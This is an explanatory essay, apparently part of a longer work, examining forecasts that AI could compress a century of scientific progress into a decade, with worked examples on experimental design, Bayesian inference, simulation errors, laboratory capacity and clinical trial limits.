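In Benjamin Jones's model, AI that did all the human work in research could speed up research at most 36-fold if instruments stayed as they are. That limit would rise if researchers could learn the same things from fewer experiments, if simulations replaced some experiments, or if machines built many more laboratories. Amodei drew on all three possibilities in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted a tenfold acceleration of biology.

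### The case for a century in a decade

An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from training another pilot. Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence and lists five things that can limit what more of it achieves:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
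- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors grow until prediction fails.
- *Human constraints.* Examples are trial regulations and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to hold AI back at first and then to loosen as AI finds ways around them. He predicts that once AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields exist and run as millions of copies, they could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

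The forecast depends on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Amodei thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as frequent, because the same few people make them repeatedly, often with little funding and years after they became possible.

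This evidence is suggestive, but researchers who succeed once also get better laboratories and students, which may be why they succeed again. CRISPR fits the argument only partly. Biologists noticed its odd repeated DNA in bacteria in 1987 and turned it into an editing tool in 2012, but for most of that time nobody knew what the repeats did. In 2005 several teams compared stored DNA sequences and guessed that the repeats were part of an immune system, and an experiment confirmed this in 2007. An AI could probably have made the guess sooner, but someone would still have had to sequence the DNA and run the experiment.

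The benefit of building more laboratories also depends on how many discoveries need earlier ones. If a century of progress consists of 100 major discoveries, each taking two years of laboratory work, enough laboratories could make them all in two years, provided none depends on another. If they form chains of ten, they will take 20 years however many laboratories there are. Amodei thinks that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, but is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. On the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* includes the opposite criticism, that nobody can be confident there are no ways to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. Finding such a way seems more plausible for a slow laboratory test than for a disease that progresses slowly.

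*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, also predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but bases this on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI researchers that the world's chips could run grows about 25-fold a year, because each year models become ten times as efficient to run and the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold. If AI research effort came to match human effort, the total would grow about 13-fold in the following year. But this calculation covers only thinking, and the paper predicts smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

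Blekhman argues that thinking is a small part of most biomedical projects. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5%. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many more months. But Blekhman is describing current tools and a fixed list of experiments, while Amodei has in mind an AI that also directs the experiments and invents new methods, which could change the experiments a project needs.

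### How the forecast changed in 2026

Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI of this kind could be one to two years away, and repeated that the response time of the physical world might limit it. In July, he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In an August post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, he said it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years.

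Amodei made the boldest version of this claim on 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. Nine days later, when trading began, he returned to the milder claim that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, and added that clinical trials still take time, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

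These predictions differ because a century's worth of discoveries could arrive while most of the resulting drugs were still in trials. For a disease to become a relic, companies also have to test the treatments, manufacture them and get them to patients. Kalinic cites a social media user's count in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years from first human test to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials today would win approval in 2040. For the November prediction to come true, trials would therefore have to be much shorter, as well as discovery much faster. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, called the prediction "not likely" for this reason and because so much of biology is still unknown.

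### Choosing the test that separates the hypotheses

AI could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing more informative ones. Suppose a nutrient mixture has eight ingredients, and exactly one of them is killing the cells grown in the mixture. A biologist who tests one ingredient at a time may need seven tests. Testing four ingredients together rules out half of the eight, whether or not the cells die. Three such tests always find the harmful ingredient, because they narrow the possibilities from eight to four, then two, then one.

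Eight equally likely answers amount to three bits of uncertainty, by the formula in the section on the James Webb telescope. Testing one ingredient removes 0.54 bits on average, while testing four together removes one bit.

The biologist can even run the three tests at the same time. She numbers the ingredients from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111). The first test uses a mixture of every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and the third every ingredient whose third digit is 1. If only the first and third mixtures kill the cells, the ingredient responsible is 101, or number 5. The table assumes that each test takes a month.

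| Method | Tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One ingredient at a time, in sequence | Up to 7 | Up to 7 months |
| One ingredient per test, all at once | 7 | 1 month |
| Halving, with each test based on the last result | 3 | 3 months |
| Halving by binary number, all at once | 3 | 1 month |

Better experimental design always saves laboratory capacity here, but it only sometimes saves time. A laboratory with plenty of space would finish sooner by testing every ingredient at once than by waiting for each result before choosing the next test.

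The savings grow with the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 suspected ingredients, halving takes ten tests instead of up to 999. Halving is less reliable in real experiments, because two ingredients may be harmful only in combination and tests can give wrong answers. If each test is wrong one time in ten, three tests identify the right ingredient only 73% of the time. The method also fails if the true cause is not on the list.

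*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this principle to find hidden scientific laws. A small language model proposes many candidate laws, and a larger one picks the main contenders. The system then runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most, fits the laws to the new data and repeats. Once one law fits consistently, even when the system randomly leaves out or repeats some of the data, it switches to experiments that measure that law's constants more precisely. The next table shows how often the system recovered the exact law or network.

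| Task | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered laws of physics | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| Rates of enzyme reactions | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Networks of genes that switch one another on or off | 31.1% | 6.7% |

The best competing methods needed roughly two to five times as many experiments, and sometimes more, to match LLM-AutoSciLab. On the enzyme tasks, the closest competitor chose its experiments using a fixed set of candidate laws. It solved 78% of the easy tasks, compared with 56% for LLM-AutoSciLab, but none of the hard ones, of which LLM-AutoSciLab solved 43%. The language models therefore seem to have helped mainly by suggesting laws that a standard list would not include.

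All of these experiments were simulations, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully represent the noise, failures and costs of a physical laboratory. However, the system ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably propose better laws.

If a threefold saving carried over to real laboratories, it would help as much as tripling the number of laboratories. Phase 3 drug trials would not shrink in the same way, because each usually tests only one hypothesis.

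The most informative experiment may be impractical. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for an eye disease that causes blindness. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay points out that the laboratory replaced the cells and test material Robin proposed with others it could obtain more quickly. The reader suggests testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones to find out whether the AI's ranking raises the hit rate.

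### Inferring a lot from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued that a superintelligence would need far less data than human scientists do. In the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he imagined one watching a video of a falling apple. By the third frame, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as the leading explanation.

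A simple calculation gives this some support. If each bit of data halves the number of possible theories, 100 bits are enough to pick one theory out of about 10³⁰, and a single video frame contains millions of bits. Scientists have also been slow to use data they already had. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, but Einstein did not explain the difference until 1915.

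Most of the bits in a video, however, reveal nothing about which theory of gravity is right. Bayes' rule gives the odds between theories A and B after seeing data D:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)].

If both theories make the data equally likely, the last ratio is one and the odds don't change, no matter how intelligent the observer is. For an apple falling on Earth, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little to show up in a video. A superintelligence might think of relativity after three frames, but the video would give it no reason to prefer relativity to Newton's theory. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measured how much the Sun bent their light. This measurement could distinguish the two theories because Einstein's predicted twice as much bending as Newton's.

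Kabra and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. PySR, a standard equation-fitting program, fitted the data in 75% of their physics tasks but found the correct law in only 24%. In the other tasks where it fitted the data, it had found a different equation.

Biology depends even more on measurement. A theory of gravity can be simple, so a preference for simple theories helps narrow the choice. But which protein drives a disease depends largely on accidents of evolution, so the simplest answer isn't especially likely to be true. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* similarly argues that AI cannot simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. A superintelligence would probably learn far more from existing archives than people have. But if two explanations of a disease fit everything in the archives equally well, someone still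 has to make a new measurement to choose between them.

### Where simulations can replace experiments

A simulation can replace an experiment when researchers know the equations and have checked the results under the conditions that matter. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of gravitational waves, where simulated signals help physicists recognise real ones. Nobody could stage a collision between black holes to see what its signal looks like. Weather forecasters also have equations for the atmosphere, but Transformer notes that biologists can't even list everything the body contains.

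Even good equations are not enough to forecast a chaotic system far ahead. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only about a week, and another week requires another tenfold improvement.

Simulations are least reliable under conditions where nobody has tested them. Suppose the true rate of an enzyme reaction is s/(1 + s), where s is the concentration of the starting material in suitable units, but a simulation uses s as the rate.

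| Concentration (s) | Simulated rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 |

A chemist who works at concentrations around 0.01, with measurements accurate to 5%, will find nothing wrong with the simulation. At a concentration of 10, where nearly all the enzyme molecules are occupied, the simulated rate is 11 times too high. More computing power would not correct this error. Correcting it requires a measurement at high concentration, and an AI can help by working out that rival models disagree there.

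Using AI to search for the best design can make such errors worse. If it looks for the fastest reaction in this simulation, it will choose the highest concentration allowed, where the simulation is most wrong. Searching among many candidates also favours those whose performance the simulation overestimates. If the simulation's errors vary as much between candidates as their real performance does, and both follow bell curves, the top candidate will on average have only half its predicted advantage.

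Researchers can reduce the total number of experiments even if they use simulations only as filters, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. A laboratory that uses some of its tests to check the simulation under new conditions can then trust it under those conditions and skip many later tests.

Amodei hopes for something similar in medicine, with cell tests, animal tests or simulations that predict much more accurately what happens in patients. Researchers could check these methods against completed trials straight away. That would work best for new drugs that resemble old ones, because a drug that acts in an entirely new way may have no comparable past trial.

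### More laboratories, and machines to build them

The simplest way to expand a laboratory is to run it with more spare capacity. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. Capable also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

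A standard formula from queueing theory shows why standby capacity helps so much. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length, and a machine is busy a fraction u of the time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length. When the machine is busy 90% of the time, jobs wait an average of nine job lengths. If the laboratory buys a second machine and splits the work evenly, each is busy 45% of the time and the average wait falls by more than 90%, to 0.8 job lengths.

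A much larger expansion would need machines that build machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to do the physical work too. Today a company that builds another factory has to find people to staff it. If factories could also build the robots that staff them, almost all output could go into building more factories, robots and power stations.

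Binder uses official 2017 US tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. At that rate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

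The early years would be slower, because few robots exist now and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. The next table compares these rates with recent growth in China's spending on scientific buildings and equipment. According to Republic of Science, that spending more than tripled between 2015 and 2024, growing by at least 13% a year.

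| Growth path | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% a year, as in China's spending | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| First doubling in four years, then one every two years | 2.8 times | 16 times |
| Doubling every year | 32 times | 1,024 times |

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes even faster growth in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the factories, and finally very small machines build things almost atom by atom. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold, through more productive workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs. In the last stage, physical labour might double in days or weeks. Doubling every week for a year would multiply it about 4.5 quadrillion times, so that pace could not last long. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform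 the physical world?*, discuss natural resources as a limit on such growth.

Binder's estimate is the most useful of these because it starts from measured flows of goods, but it depends on AI that can run robots as well as people can, and Binder says current systems are not close to this. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, said in September that using AI to automate laboratory work was in its "very early innings", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Anthropic has built a physical biology laboratory, and Kauderer-Abrams expects real experiments to remain the final test for some time.

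The tables also describe industry as a whole. A growing robot economy could soon make many more furnaces, freezers and pipetting robots, because they resemble ordinary industrial goods. Unusual instruments would take longer. Webb's builders spent much of their 17 years designing and testing parts that nobody had made before, and extra factories would not have removed that work.

For now, expanding laboratory capacity depends mostly on governments. Republic of Science reports that China is building more than 90 very large research facilities. The United States has the Genesis Mission at its national laboratories and older programmes that pay for shared instruments. Republic of Science argues that the United States could keep its lead in AI and still fall behind in science if it lacks the capacity to test ideas. The number of facilities is at best a rough guide to that capacity, because they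 may not have the instruments with the longest queues.

### Volunteers, ageing and rare events

Binder argues that people freed from other work could do the tasks that robots can't. If only one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This argument applies to the staff who nurse trial patients but not to the patients, because healthy people freed from other jobs cannot take the place of people with lung fibrosis.

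Trials could still recruit many more existing patients. With full participation, the RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments would have had nearly seven times as many patients. Robots and cheap transport could help people who live far from a hospital take part. But patients would still have to agree, and Amodei does not expect well-designed AI to override laws or harm people to get results sooner.

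Ageing is a harder case. Amodei suggests that AI-driven biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Someone who is 60 in 2026 will not turn 150 until 2116, so nobody could confirm this directly within a decade. A large trial could detect a more limited benefit within months. Suppose 10,000 very old people join, half of them take a drug, and 5% of the untreated people die each year. If the drug immediately halves the risk of death, the trial needs about 88 deaths to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit, which would take about three months. The trial would not show whether the benefit lasts for decades or whether younger people should take the drug.

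Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological measure of ageing, one that a drug can improve only by slowing ageing. Such a measure would be a surrogate endpoint, and researchers would have to check it against how long people live. Stored blood from older cohorts could provide part of that check, because many of the donors have died, but it could not show how the measure behaves in people who take a new drug.

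Building larger detectors can also help scientists study some events that nobody can produce, such as supernovae. The number of neutrinos (nearly massless particles) that a detector catches from a supernova grows in proportion to the detector's size and falls with the square of the distance. A detector 100 times as large could therefore catch as many neutrinos from a supernova ten times as far away, which would bring many more galaxies within range.
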